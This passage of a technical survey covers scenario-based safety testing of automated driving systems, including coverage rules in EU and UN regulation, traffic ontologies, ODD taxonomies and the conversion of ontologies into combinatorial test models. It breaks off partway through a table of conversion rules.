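# Combinatorial Generation of Driving Scenarios from Ontologies and the Measurement of Scenario Coverage

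## Testing driving systems with scenarios

Scenario-based testing checks the safety of vehicles that drive themselves, wholly or in part. Engineers write scenarios, run the driving system through each one, usually in a computer simulation, and judge how it behaves. A scenario describes a traffic situation by specifying the road, the weather, the other road users and their movements over time, and the tested vehicle's starting state. Far more scenarios are possible than anyone can run, so engineers have to choose a set of them, called a scenario suite, and justify their choice.

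One family of methods for choosing test scenarios starts from an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in the road environment. Engineers turn the ontology into a list of variables with a few values each, and an algorithm picks a small suite of scenarios in which every small combination of values appears at least once. The share of these combinations that a suite contains is one measure of its coverage. There are others, and a suite can score 100% on one measure and poorly on another.

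### Driving systems and simulators

The engineering society SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, place the main division between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the system only assists the driver, who remains responsible for everything. Adaptive cruise control, for instance, adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead. From level 3, the system performs the whole driving task and counts as an automated driving system. At level 3, a person must still be ready to take over. A level 4 system, such as a local driverless taxi, handles its own failures but works only under specified conditions, and a level 5 system would have no such limits. The distinction matters when reading experiments because researchers sometimes test an assistance function and draw conclusions about automated driving.

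Most automated driving systems have a chain of modules. Sensors collect data, perception software identifies what is around the car, a planner chooses a path, and a controller steers and brakes. A simulator runs this chain in a closed loop. It computes what the sensors would detect, receives the steering and braking commands, advances the virtual car by a fraction of a second, and repeats. Most of the system-level studies that Tang and colleagues discuss rely on simulators because real-world testing is so expensive. Simulators also let engineers repeat the same near miss many times with one detail changed, without risking injury. However, simulated camera images differ from real ones.

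### Why counting kilometres does not work

Without scenarios, it is hard to test a driving system by driving it a lot and counting the accidents, because deadly accidents are rare, even with human drivers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours.

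To show with 95% confidence, by driving alone, that its system meets this target, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Ruling out a rate of 10⁻⁷ or worse requires that chance to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/λ hours. At an average of 50 km/h, 30 million hours is 1.5 billion kilometres, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night 34 years. If one person dies, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours. After a substantial change to the software, the old hours may no longer count.

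*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) uses the established name for this problem, the "approval-trap", and also puts the test distance needed in the billions of kilometres. A large fleet in service may eventually drive that far, but it needs approval before it can enter service.

Most of those kilometres would also be uneventful, with one car following another in dry weather. Scenario-based testing skips them. However, ordinary driving is a fair sample of the traffic it passes through and a hand-picked suite of scenarios is not, so passing 99% of the scenarios does not imply any particular accident rate. Estimating that rate from the test results would require knowing how often each scenario occurs on the road.

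### From a sentence to a runnable test

The choice of scenarios for a test suite depends first on the system's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed it, including road types, areas, speeds, weather and times of day. An automated parking system may have a single car park as its ODD. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer sets the boundaries of the ODD, and the vehicle must detect when it reaches them and come to a safe stop. A narrow ODD requires fewer test scenarios but makes the vehicle less useful.

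Within the ODD, engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a statement in plain words: *a pedestrian crosses a city street in front of the car, away from any marked crossing.* A logical scenario names the parameters and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario fixes every parameter at one value, so that a simulator can run it. For the pedestrian, with ranges made up for illustration, the two lower levels could look like this:

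| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 30 to 60 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Speed of the pedestrian | 3 to 5 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Distance from the car to the pedestrian's path when the pedestrian steps out | 15 to 60 m | 25 m |
| Light | day or night | night |
| Road surface | dry or wet | dry |

The upper speeds come from the EU regulation, which requires the vehicle to avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view at car speeds up to 60 km/h and walking speeds up to 5 km/h.

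Light and road surface are discrete parameters, each with a short list of possible values. The speeds and the distance are continuous, so the logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones. Even with coarse steps of 1 km/h for the car, 0.5 km/h for the pedestrian and 1 m for the distance, it contains 28,520, and it covers only one pedestrian on one street. Birkemeyer and Schaefer, in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, modelled the motorway situations relevant to an adaptive cruise control, allowing only three values for each continuous parameter, and counted 152 trillion concrete scenarios. At one minute each, a single simulator would need about 290 million years to run them all.

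Running a concrete scenario produces a record of where each road user was at each moment. Testers use a rule, called the oracle, to turn that record into a pass or a fail. The simplest oracle is "no collision", but it passes a car that stops ten centimetres short of the pedestrian. Many oracles therefore also measure how close the road users came to colliding. The most common measure is time to collision (TTC), the time left before impact if nobody changed speed. When one car follows another, TTC is the gap divided by the difference in speed. For a crossing pedestrian, the EU regulation defines TTC as the car's distance from the pedestrian's line of movement divided by the car's speed. In the concrete scenario above, 25 m at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) gives a TTC of 1.8 seconds at the moment the pedestrian steps out.

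Is that enough time to stop? The regulation contains a formula for road users who enter the vehicle's path, including pedestrians who may start to cross. The vehicle must avoid the collision if the TTC at that moment is above

v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the relative speed, β the braking deceleration (6 m/s² for a vehicle with seated and belted passengers), ρ the 0.1 seconds before braking begins and τ the 0.3 seconds until the brakes reach full force. At 50 km/h the threshold comes to 1.41 seconds, or a distance of 19.5 m. So at 25 m the car has to stop in time, and hitting the pedestrian is a failure. Move the pedestrian to 18 m and leave everything else alone, and the TTC drops to 1.3 seconds. By this formula, the collision no longer counts against the car. The right verdict can change inside a single logical scenario, which means that the oracle needs as much care as the choice of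 parameter values. A suite can contain exactly the right situation and still miss the fault because the oracle was too lenient.

TTC is only one candidate metric. Tang and colleagues report that Jahangirova and others proposed a set of driving-quality metrics and found that the best 26, used together, made an effective oracle.

### What ISO 21448 requires

ISO 21448, the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), put scenarios at the centre of safety testing. It deals with harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun.

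Birkemeyer and Schaefer derive two requirements for a scenario suite from the standard. The suite must sufficiently cover all the scenarios that can occur in the ODD, and it must help make the set of hazardous scenarios as small as possible. A scenario is hazardous if something in it, such as the low sun, turns a weakness of the system into behaviour that could hurt someone. Testing finds hazardous scenarios, including ones nobody had thought of, and engineers then shrink the set by improving the system or excluding the conditions that cause them from the ODD.

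The first demand calls for spreading tests evenly over everything that can happen, regardless of the system under test, but the second favours concentrating them where that system is weak.

ISO 21448 does not settle how much coverage is sufficient. Birkemeyer and Schaefer found no coverage criterion in it, no method for generating scenarios and no way to assess a finished suite. *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, by Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues, adds that the standard contains no concrete strategy for choosing parameter values. In the pedestrian example, a manufacturer could therefore run all 28,520 variants or a dozen and call either sufficient, provided it can argue the case. Mühlenstädt and Bause, by contrast, credit ISO 21448 with defining coverage criteria and their measurement. But they cite no criterion from it and describe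 another standard, UL 4600, in the same words, so the more specific criticism is more convincing.

ISO has also published a series of standards on test scenarios for automated driving. ISO 34502 lays out a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, ISO 34503 covers how to specify an ODD, and ISO 34505 covers how to evaluate scenarios and derive test cases from them.

### What regulators require on coverage

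ISO standards are voluntary unless a law refers to them. The EU regulation of 2022 is binding and lists a minimum set of situations, including lane changes, turning across traffic, emergency braking and motorway entry. The manufacturer must use those that are relevant to the system's ODD. It must also generate further scenarios to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations" and document how it did so. The regulation uses "critical" more broadly than most research does, to mean rare or difficult conditions that call for an emergency response, whether or not the system handles them well. The parameter values should go beyond those in existing databases.

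The approval authority then checks whether the validation plans are robust. The regulation gives "reasonable coverage" of the chosen scenarios as an example of what to look for, and allows for minimum coverage thresholds but sets none. Simulation can supply part of the evidence but cannot replace the prescribed physical tests.

This regulation is in force as amended in March 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed rules for automated valet parking, as a step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type and year for that use. The new tests require the tester to place the smallest object the system is claimed to detect at up to eight kinds of spot, including behind a curve on a ramp. Covering the scenarios by enumeration is feasible here because a car park is a limited environment and the vehicle moves at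 30 km/h at most.

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One part of the package, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet law as of December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. An official of the responsible working party, quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*, expects it to enter into force in January 2027.

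The draft goes further than the EU text on coverage. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage and has good reason to overstate the requirement, but the quoted text is clear enough. The manufacturer must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", and assessors judge the results from simulation, test track and public road together. According to an annex, coverage can refer both to the scenarios used in the tests and to the driving skills the system showed in them.

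The manufacturer sets the targets. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe) and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. An April proposal to clarify one of the scenario paragraphs, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), similarly encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose and drops an earlier reference to statistical methods for working out how many they need.

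A manufacturer will soon have to report a coverage figure in many countries, and it will largely decide what the figure measures and how high it has to be.

### Three ways to obtain scenarios

Birkemeyer and Schaefer reviewed 150 articles on generating scenarios and named three main approaches. Data-driven methods take scenarios, or the statistics of their parameters, from recordings of real traffic. Optimisation-based methods search for failures by running a scenario, measuring how close the system came to failing, and adjusting the parameters to bring it closer. Combinatorial methods break the road environment down into elements, such as rain, a bend or a lorry ahead, and put these together systematically so that every combination up to a certain size occurs in at least one test.

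None of the approaches in the review met both demands of ISO 21448. Combination helps meet the first, but it can only combine elements that someone has listed. Search helps meet the second because it looks for the weak points of a particular system.

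## Describing the road environment with ontologies and operational design domains

Before an algorithm can combine rain, a bend and a lorry, someone has to specify these elements, the values they can take and which of them can occur together. The simplest format is a list of parameters. An ontology takes far more work, but it can also record how things relate to each other, such as which car is behind which lorry. Feature models and operational design domain taxonomies are also common, and all four formats omit some information.

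### What an ontology contains

*A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing* (Zipfl, Koch and Zöllner, 2023) lists the parts of an ontology: concepts, relations, individuals, attributes and axioms. A concept is a kind of thing, such as a vehicle, and an individual is one particular thing, such as the lorry in the right-hand lane. Attributes hold values, such as a speed, and relations link things to each other. Axioms are statements that restrict what the other parts can mean.

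Two kinds of link, inheritance and composition, give an ontology most of its structure. Inheritance makes one concept a special case of another. For example, a lorry is a vehicle, so it has the speed and position that all vehicles have. Composition links a whole to its parts, such as a road to its lanes.

The exact definition comes from description logic, a family of formal logics in which a program can always work out whether a statement follows. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*, define an ontology as a pair (T, A). The T-box, T, is a finite set of general statements about concepts and relations. The A-box, A, is a finite set of facts about individuals. A concept stands for a set of individuals and a relation for a set of pairs. A tiny ontology of a motorway could look like this:

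| Statement | Box | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry ⊑ Vehicle | T | Every lorry is a vehicle (inheritance) |
| Road ⊑ ∃hasPart.Lane | T | Every road has at least one lane as a part (composition) |
| Motorway ⊓ ∃hasPart.PedestrianCrossing ⊑ ⊥ | T | No motorway has a pedestrian crossing |
| Lorry(a), Car(b) | A | a is a lorry and b is a car |
| drivesBehind(b, a) | A | b drives behind a |

A program called a reasoner derives whatever follows from these statements, for example that *a* is a vehicle. If someone adds a motorway with a pedestrian crossing, the reasoner reports a contradiction. Engineers often add if-then rules, which can include arithmetic. For instance, a rule can label a car as tailgating when its gap to the car ahead is below some value.

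Even specialists mix up inheritance and composition. A.U.T.O., the ontology of urban traffic that Westhofen and colleagues published, makes every cloud part of exactly one sky and also declares clouds and skies disjoint. These statements are compatible, because disjoint only means that nothing is both a cloud and a sky, and a part need not be the same kind of thing as the whole. A wheel, for example, is part of a car without being a car. In *Enhancing Scenario-based Testing for Automated Driving Systems*, Cui, Dicheva and colleagues wrongly consider the two statements incompatible and report them as a modelling error.

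Reasoners also treat a missing statement as unknown, not as false. If the A-box lists no pedestrian, the reasoner does not infer that the road is free of pedestrians. This "open-world assumption" suits a car interpreting its sensor data, since the sensors may have missed someone. It is awkward for generating tests, because the generator needs a finite list of everything that could be there.

### Parameter lists, feature models and ODD taxonomies

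A parameter list contains only names and values, so a test generator that uses it directly will combine values that cannot occur together. *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer, 2017) reports this problem for an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder of motorways. Combining database entries produced many scenes that were physically impossible or made no sense. Some of the missing knowledge, such as which operating mode the vehicle may use beside a slip road, ended up as exceptions in the combination step, so a safety reviewer reading the database would not have found it.

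A feature model adds rules about which choices go together. The format comes from software product lines, where it describes the variants of a product. Features are arranged in a tree, and each child feature is mandatory, optional, or part of a group from which one must choose exactly one or at least one. Extra constraints state that one feature requires or excludes another. A selection that obeys all these rules is a valid configuration. Because the model allows only the features in the tree, a solver can list or count the valid configurations. A solver can do the same for an ontology only if someone first limits the number of individuals and closes the list of concepts.

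The weakness of a basic feature model is that each feature occurs at most once. Two lorries require two features, "lorry 1" and "lorry 2", and "behind" requires a separate feature for every ordered pair of vehicles, which makes 20 for five vehicles. An ontology can use a single "behind" relation for any number of vehicles.

An ODD taxonomy is a hierarchy of operating conditions. The one in ISO 34503 has three main branches: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Unlike the other formats, an ODD specifies which of these conditions the system can handle. An ontology may include heavy rain and link it to slippery roads, but the manufacturer decides whether a particular car may drive in it. However, a taxonomy alone cannot express that a condition is acceptable only in combination with another, such as rain at low speed.

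Usage of these terms varies somewhat. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) treats the ontology as one half of the ODD. The other half is the taxonomy, which contains the parameters and their ranges. The ontology contains the dependencies between parameters, such as a car's minimum turning radius at a given speed.

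### The six-layer model

The six-layer model is the most common checklist in this field for deciding what to include in a description, whatever its format. It grew out of PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway driving, and *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended it to cities.

| Layer | Contents | Examples |
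|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance objects | Where and how traffic can drive | Lanes, markings, permanent signs, traffic lights, potholes |
| 2. Roadside structures | Fixed objects beside the road | Buildings, trees, guardrails, street lamps |
| 3. Temporary modifications of layers 1 and 2 | Changes that stay constant throughout the scenario | Roadwork signs, temporary markings, a fallen tree |
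| 4. Dynamic objects | Everything that moves or could move | Cars (including parked ones), pedestrians, animals, a rolling ball |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Weather, light and the state of the road surface | Rain, fog, the position of the sun, ice, street lighting |
| 6. Digital information | Data exchange and signal states | The current colour of a traffic light, messages between vehicles, mobile coverage |

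Layers 1 to 3 do not change during a scenario, so engineers can describe a junction once and reuse that description for every recording made there.

The properties of one object can belong to different layers. A traffic light is in layer 1, but its colour is in layer 6. An event and a message about it are also in separate layers. If a car brakes for a traffic jam, the jam and the braking are in layer 4, and a radio warning about the jam is in layer 6. This separation makes it possible to describe a false warning.

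Scholtes and colleagues leave out everything that depends on a particular road user, including goals and intentions. They also exclude the friction coefficient, because it depends on the tyre as well as the road, and occlusion, because what a parked van hides depends on where the observer is. Both can be worked out from the other entries. Bagschik and colleagues instead suggest storing friction as a property of the lane and letting rain change it. This separates the road from the vehicle less strictly but is more convenient, since a simulator needs a friction value to model braking.

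Scholtes and colleagues call the six-layer model a flat, informal taxonomy, so it is not itself an ontology. A.U.T.O. is a formal version of it, with 284 concepts by Cui and colleagues' count. Westhofen and colleagues built A.U.T.O. to recognise risky circumstances in recorded traffic, and they wanted a safety reason for each concept. For example, a kindergarten near the road is worth including because children at pick-up time may behave unpredictably and force cars to brake hard. Most ontologies include concepts on their developers' judgement alone, whereas a safety assessor can dispute a stated reason like this one.

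### Ontologies for generating scenarios

As far as they could find, Bagschik and colleagues were the first to use an ontology to create traffic scenes. Earlier projects had filled the A-box from sensor data and used a reasoner to add to it. Bagschik and colleagues instead derived every A-box that the T-box permits. Their model of the German motorway had 284 classes (coincidentally the same number as A.U.T.O.), 762 logical axioms and 75 rules, and it produced more than 40,000 scenes.

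The generator starts with the road layouts permitted by German construction guidelines and works out the left-to-right order of the lanes. It then divides each lane into positions and distributes vehicles over them. With two lanes of two positions each, a car and a lorry can be arranged in 12 ways, but two cars in only 6, because swapping them changes nothing. The generator then uses rules to determine what each vehicle could do next. For example, a car can change to the left if there is a lane on its left with no vehicle beside or diagonally ahead of the car. Finally, the generator removes forbidden combinations and adds the weather.

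Which scenes to forbid is partly a choice. If two cars in a scene are about to move into the same gap, Bagschik and colleagues would delete the scene when the aim is normal driving but keep it when the aim is critical scenes. A rule that excludes nonsensical scenes from a catalogue can therefore also exclude dangerous ones.

The ontology leaves out layer 3, so its scenes contain no roadworks. Vehicles cannot stand on the hard shoulder, and rain affects neither speed limits nor manoeuvres. The output is a starting scene described in words, which still needs geometry and speeds before it can run in a simulator.

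At the University of Warwick, Bruto da Costa, Irvine and colleagues (2024), in *Ontology-based Scenario Generation for Automated Driving Systems Verification and Validation*, started from traffic law. They took the vocabulary from the ISO 34503 taxonomy and wrote rules from the UK Highway Code and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic in logic. Slightly simplified, one of their rules is:

car(c) ∧ pedestrian(p) ∧ lane(l) ∧ isOn(c, l) ∧ isOn(p, l) ∧ isFrontOf(p, c) → mustNot(c, drive)

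To obtain a test for this rule, they swap its conclusion with its conditions. They assert that the car must not drive forward, and the reasoner infers that a pedestrian is in front of it in the same lane. This inference is logically invalid, because a car may also have to wait at a red light with no pedestrian around, but it works for building a scene if the engineer chooses the rules carefully. If a red-light rule with the same conclusion were also active, the reasoner would put both the pedestrian and the red light into the scene.

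For rules about a series of actions, such as overtaking, Bruto da Costa and colleagues divide the manoeuvre into phases and set a condition for each. They call for one scenario in which all n conditions hold and one for each condition that fails, or n + 1 in total. Three conditions therefore require four scenarios, whereas testing every combination of met and unmet conditions would require eight. Their worked example, however, combines two failures. A car behind starts to overtake first, and later the overtaken car speeds up and closes the gap.

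They do not report the size of their ontology, and they demonstrate it on only a handful of rules. People have to translate each rule by hand, and the translated rules can be as vague as the legal language. For example, the Highway Code's "suitable gap" becomes a true-or-false predicate, hasSuitableGap, but someone still has to decide how many metres count as suitable.

*One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) presents a master ontology for describing corner cases, the rare events missing from most training data. It has 100 classes, 97 properties, 67 predefined individuals and 683 axioms. The ontology closely follows OpenSCENARIO, a standard file format for scenarios, so that software can convert each description into a file for the CARLA simulator. A designer writes a short script, and a program creates the individuals the scenario needs. A scenario in which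 the car drives into sudden fog needed 27 new individuals.

The ten demonstrated scenarios include a falling vending machine, a crowd of runners and a camera with a dead pixel. Together they cover every category in the corner-case taxonomy used, but only for cameras, and a separate script has to add the dead pixel. The roads come from CARLA's ready-made towns. Accordingly, Zipfl and colleagues' comparison of 19 ontologies lists this ontology as unable to describe road geometry, markings or road types. People chose all ten corner cases using the literature, online videos and brainstorming, as the ontology does not come up with them itself.

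The framework by Cui and colleagues has a smaller vocabulary than A.U.T.O., with 240 concepts, but far more restrictions, with 256 compared to 43. One of the framework's restrictions rules out a speed limit of 110 km/h at a roundabout. Its four modules cover scenery, dynamic elements, environmental conditions and testing goals. The testing goals let a tester trace a scenario back to an ability that the system should have, such as responding to other vehicles. The framework has no module for digital information, and only one property in the ontology holds a data value. Speeds and distances therefore have to come from elsewhere, and Cui and colleagues plan to take them from recorded traffic.

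Gaps of this kind are common. Zipfl and colleagues found that only 4 of the 19 ontologies can describe the condition of the road surface and only 7 can describe the environment, including weather. Some simplifications are deliberate. An ontology by Klück and others feeds a combinatorial test generator, which can handle only a limited number of values, so the ontology describes road surfaces only as dry, slippery or icy and traffic only as smooth, light, heavy or jammed.

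### Can a number show which ontology is better?

Cui and colleagues compared their ontology with A.U.T.O. and with OpenXOntology, from the automotive standards body ASAM, using four metrics of structure:

| Metric | How it is computed | A.U.T.O. | OpenXOntology | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity index | Relationships and restrictions per concept | 9.59 | 8.83 | 10.58 |
| Property utility ratio | Relationships and restrictions per property | 14.49 | 31.16 | 66.82 |
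| Redundancy ratio | 1 minus the share of distinct concepts among all nodes of the concept graph | 52.3% | 84.8% | 0% |
| Branch balance | Average entropy of the sizes of the branches | 0.86 | 1.46 | 1.76 |

Their own ontology scores best on all four, but this is weak evidence of quality. Its property utility ratio is high mainly because it has only 38 properties, compared with 188 in A.U.T.O. Deleting properties that few statements use would raise any ontology's score. The redundancy ratio penalises concepts with more than one parent, even when both parents are correct, as with an ambulance, which is both a motor vehicle and an emergency vehicle.

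Cui and colleagues also compared the ontologies with ISO 34504, the standard for categorising scenarios. They used ChatGPT to extract 495 concepts from the standard, and two people checked the list. A language model then turned every concept into a vector, and two concepts matched if the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeded 0.85. OpenXOntology had 51 matches, their own ontology 39 and A.U.T.O. 10. This reverses the order of the top two, and all three counts are small beside 495. Differences in wording may partly explain the low counts. Matching a standard's vocabulary does not show that an ontology contains what happens on real roads, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that no baseline exists for judging whether an ontology is complete.

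### ODDs that a program can check

Standards such as ISO 34503 describe ODDs largely in natural language, which software cannot check. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) turns the ISO taxonomy into templates in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. A template gives each property a type and, where useful, a permitted range and a default. Lane width, for instance, must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. The direction of travel has no default, so whoever writes an ODD must choose left or right. In one demonstration, the template capped speed limits at 30, and entering 31 produced an error identifying the violated constraint instead of an ODD. A valid ODD can be exported to common formats such as JSON for other tools.

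These checks catch impossible or missing entries but do little to capture how conditions depend on each other. Skoglund and colleagues mention that lanes must be wider than 2.6 metres if the ODD includes lorries, but their printed template applies the same range of widths with or without lorries. They present their work as a proof of concept and judge that it fulfils five of eight criteria and partly fulfils the other three. One weakness is that the templates contain no link back to the ISO taxonomy, so people have to make sure that each parameter keeps its original meaning.

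Their ODDs are restrictive, meaning that they exclude anything the author does not list. ASAM's concept for its own format, OpenODD, also describes permissive ODDs, which include everything except the listed exclusions. The difference matters most for conditions nobody thought of. For example, if a restrictive ODD does not mention volcanic ash, the car may not drive in it, but if the ODD is permissive, the manufacturer must show that the car can cope with the ash.

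### Operating conditions derived from data

Experts can usually name the range of each parameter, but they find it much harder to specify which combinations occur. Christensen and colleagues therefore derive the ODD from recorded operation. Each recorded state i, such as a particular combination of speed and altitude, gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ that equals 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions combine into a single score for any condition x:

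α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

A state belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers used held-out recordings to set the threshold so that it would wrongly exclude about 10% of states like those recorded. If some states are known to be outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearby bell-shaped functions until those states score low.

They tested the method on two versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system for which they already knew the true ODD. The version for vertical manoeuvres had 622,110 recorded states, and the one for horizontal manoeuvres had 385,925. More than 99% of the test conditions inside the derived ODD were also inside the true one. But the derived ODD included only 59% of the conditions inside the true ODD for the vertical version and 46% for the horizontal one. The 10% limit applies only to conditions that resemble the recordings, which don't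 cover large parts of the true ODD.

The obvious alternative, drawing the smallest convex shape around all the data, has the opposite problem of including too much. In a test with a deliberately excluded region, it wrongly accepted 55% of the points from that region. The new method accepted 4%, and 0.6% once it was given examples of excluded states.

Nobody has shown that this method works for road traffic, where conditions include objects and their relations as well as numbers. More basically, the method finds conditions where data are dense, which are not necessarily conditions where driving is safe. It keeps a dangerous condition in the ODD if the fleet met it often, and excludes a harmless one that the fleet never met. Christensen and colleagues therefore offer it as a supplement to expert judgement.

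### Hard cases

Behaviour over time is difficult to describe because basic description logic cannot represent time. If the A-box puts a car on lane 1 and also on lane 2, the reasoner treats both as true at once. For a car that cuts in ahead of the tested vehicle, Bagschik and colleagues would record the starting positions and the label "lane change". Bogdoll and colleagues would write a storyboard of events, each with a trigger and an action, such as "when the gap is below 10 metres, change lane". The storyboard is precise enough to run, but a simulation is needed to find out whether the cars will collide, because a reasoner cannot infer this from the storyboard.

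Cui and colleagues divide the road around the tested car into numbered cells and describe a cut-in as the cell sequence 45-21-13-9. Such sequences are easy to list, combine and look up in recorded traffic. However, each cell is as long as the distance the tested car travels in a set time, which is about 19 metres for one second at 70 km/h. A comfortable cut-in and a near miss can therefore have the same sequence.

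Bagschik and colleagues set the limit for temporary traffic arrangements at one day, which would make almost every construction site permanent. Scholtes and colleagues found that German regulations have a category of temporary road markings for more than 180 days and a three-month limit for temporary structures, and they decided against a fixed threshold. Their model puts roadwork signs and markings in layer 3 but an excavator in layer 4, because it can move. A tree is in layer 2 while it stands, in layer 4 while it falls and in layer 3 once it lies on the road. The layers therefore classify states of objects, and an ontology that treated them as mutually exclusive classes of objects would have to represent the tree as three different objects.

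A police officer waving traffic through a red light is harder still to represent. The six-layer model classifies the officer as a pedestrian, optionally marked as on duty, and places the red light in layer 6, but it does not give the officer priority over the light. An ontology with traffic rules could include that priority, but only as an explicit exception to the rule about red lights. In the Pkl templates, an author can allow or exclude temporary lane markings but cannot state which markings apply when old and new ones are both visible.

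Finally, some objects belong to no class. Westhofen and colleagues point out that new kinds of road user can appear in cities without warning, as electric scooters did. A parameter list or feature model cannot represent such an object until someone adds a value for it. An ontology can include it immediately, since an individual does not need a specific class, and both the six-layer model and Bogdoll and colleagues' ontology have a category for miscellaneous objects. The vending machine was placed in this category, together with a 3D model for the simulator.

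But the category adds almost no knowledge. No rule about pedestrians or vehicles applies to a miscellaneous object, and the reasoner cannot derive whether a car may drive over it or whether it is likely to move. A generator that works through the listed concepts will also never produce a vending machine by itself, so a person had to think of the one that fell onto the road.

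## Turning an ontology into variables, values and constraints

An algorithm that combines scenario elements needs the ontology's concepts and relations converted into an input model, which consists of variables, a finite list of values for each variable, and constraints. A test assigns one value to every variable. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) calls a test valid if it satisfies every constraint, and defines the test space as the set of all valid tests. The algorithm cannot generate a test for a situation outside the test space.

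Engineers can write the input model by hand. The testing tool *ComOpT* (2021), for example, starts from a list of categories and a stored list of impossible combinations. This is slow for an ontology with hundreds of concepts, and engineers have to update the lists whenever the ontology changes. Researchers at Graz University of Technology therefore automated the step in 2018. Modelling choices matter just as much with automation. Baumann, Koroglu and Wotawa argue in *On the Impact of Input Models on the Fault Detection Capabilities* that how engineers abstract the input model notably affects which faults the tests can find.

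### The ontology as a tuple

The Graz conversion requires a simpler kind of ontology than description logic allows. In a lecture on the method, Wotawa (2022), in *Testing Autonomous and Automated Driving Functions*, defines an ontology as a tuple (C, A, D, ω, R, τ, ψ). The right-hand column below applies the definition to a small made-up example, a pedestrian crossing the road in front of the tested car:

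| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C | The concepts | Scenario, Environment, Road, Pedestrian |
| A | The attributes | light, weather, shape, visibility, age |
| D | All values that attributes can take | night, day, rain, dry, and so on |
| ω | The attributes of each concept, with their values | ω(Road) = {(shape, {curve, straight})} |
| R | The pairs of related concepts | (Scenario, Environment), (Scenario, Road), (Scenario, Pedestrian) |
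| τ | The type of each relation: i for inheritance, c for composition | c for all three |
| ψ | The minimum and maximum number of parts in each composition | (1, 1) for all three |

This tuple leaves out much of what an ontology can express. It cannot hold the axiom that no motorway has a pedestrian crossing, so someone has to add that to the finished input model as a constraint. The only relations it can hold are inheritance and composition, so the modeller has to replace a relation like "drives behind" with an attribute, such as a car's position relative to the tested car. Attributes can only take values from a list, so someone must first reduce speeds and distances to a few values.

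The ontology must also be well-formed. It needs exactly one root, meaning a concept that no relation leads to. In the example the root is Scenario, and each test describes one instance of it. The relations must not form a cycle, because the algorithm follows them downwards and a cycle would keep it from finishing. This rules out some reasonable models, such as one that represents car transporters by allowing a vehicle to have other vehicles as parts. Every leaf, meaning a concept that no relation leads from, must have at least one attribute, because otherwise it would have no values to contribute to a test.

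### A five-variable example

Attributes are the easiest part to convert. Each attribute of a concept becomes a variable, with the attribute's values as its domain, and no constraints are necessary. The example ontology has five attributes and therefore gives five variables:

| Number | Variable | Harder value | Easier value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | night | day |
| 2 | Weather | rain | dry |
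| 3 | Road | curve | straight |
| 4 | Visibility of the pedestrian | hidden by a parked car | visible |
| 5 | Age of the pedestrian | child | adult |

The five variables have two values each, so the test space contains 2⁵ = 32 scenarios. The model has no constraints because all 32 can occur on a real road. Each scenario lists the variables' values in the same order, and (night, rain, curve, hidden, child) has the harder value for every variable.

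These are abstract scenarios. They do not specify how fast the car is going, how sharp the curve is or when the pedestrian steps out.

### The rules for inheritance and composition

The other two rules use test suites for the lower concepts. In the table, M(x) is the input model of concept x, and ε is an empty value. CT(M, t) is a test suite of strength t for the model M, meaning that it contains every valid combination of values of any t variables.

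| Case | Variables | Values | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept c with attributes a₁ to aₙ | c_a₁ to c_aₙ | The values that ω lists for each attribute | None |
| Concept c with sub-concepts c₁ to cₙ | One variable, c | All tests in CT(M(c₁), t) to CT(M(cₙ), t) | None |
| Concept c with up to m parts of type p | p¹ to pᵐ | All tests in CT(M(p), t), and ε | If the minimum is one: p¹ ≠ ε or … or pᵐ ≠ ε |

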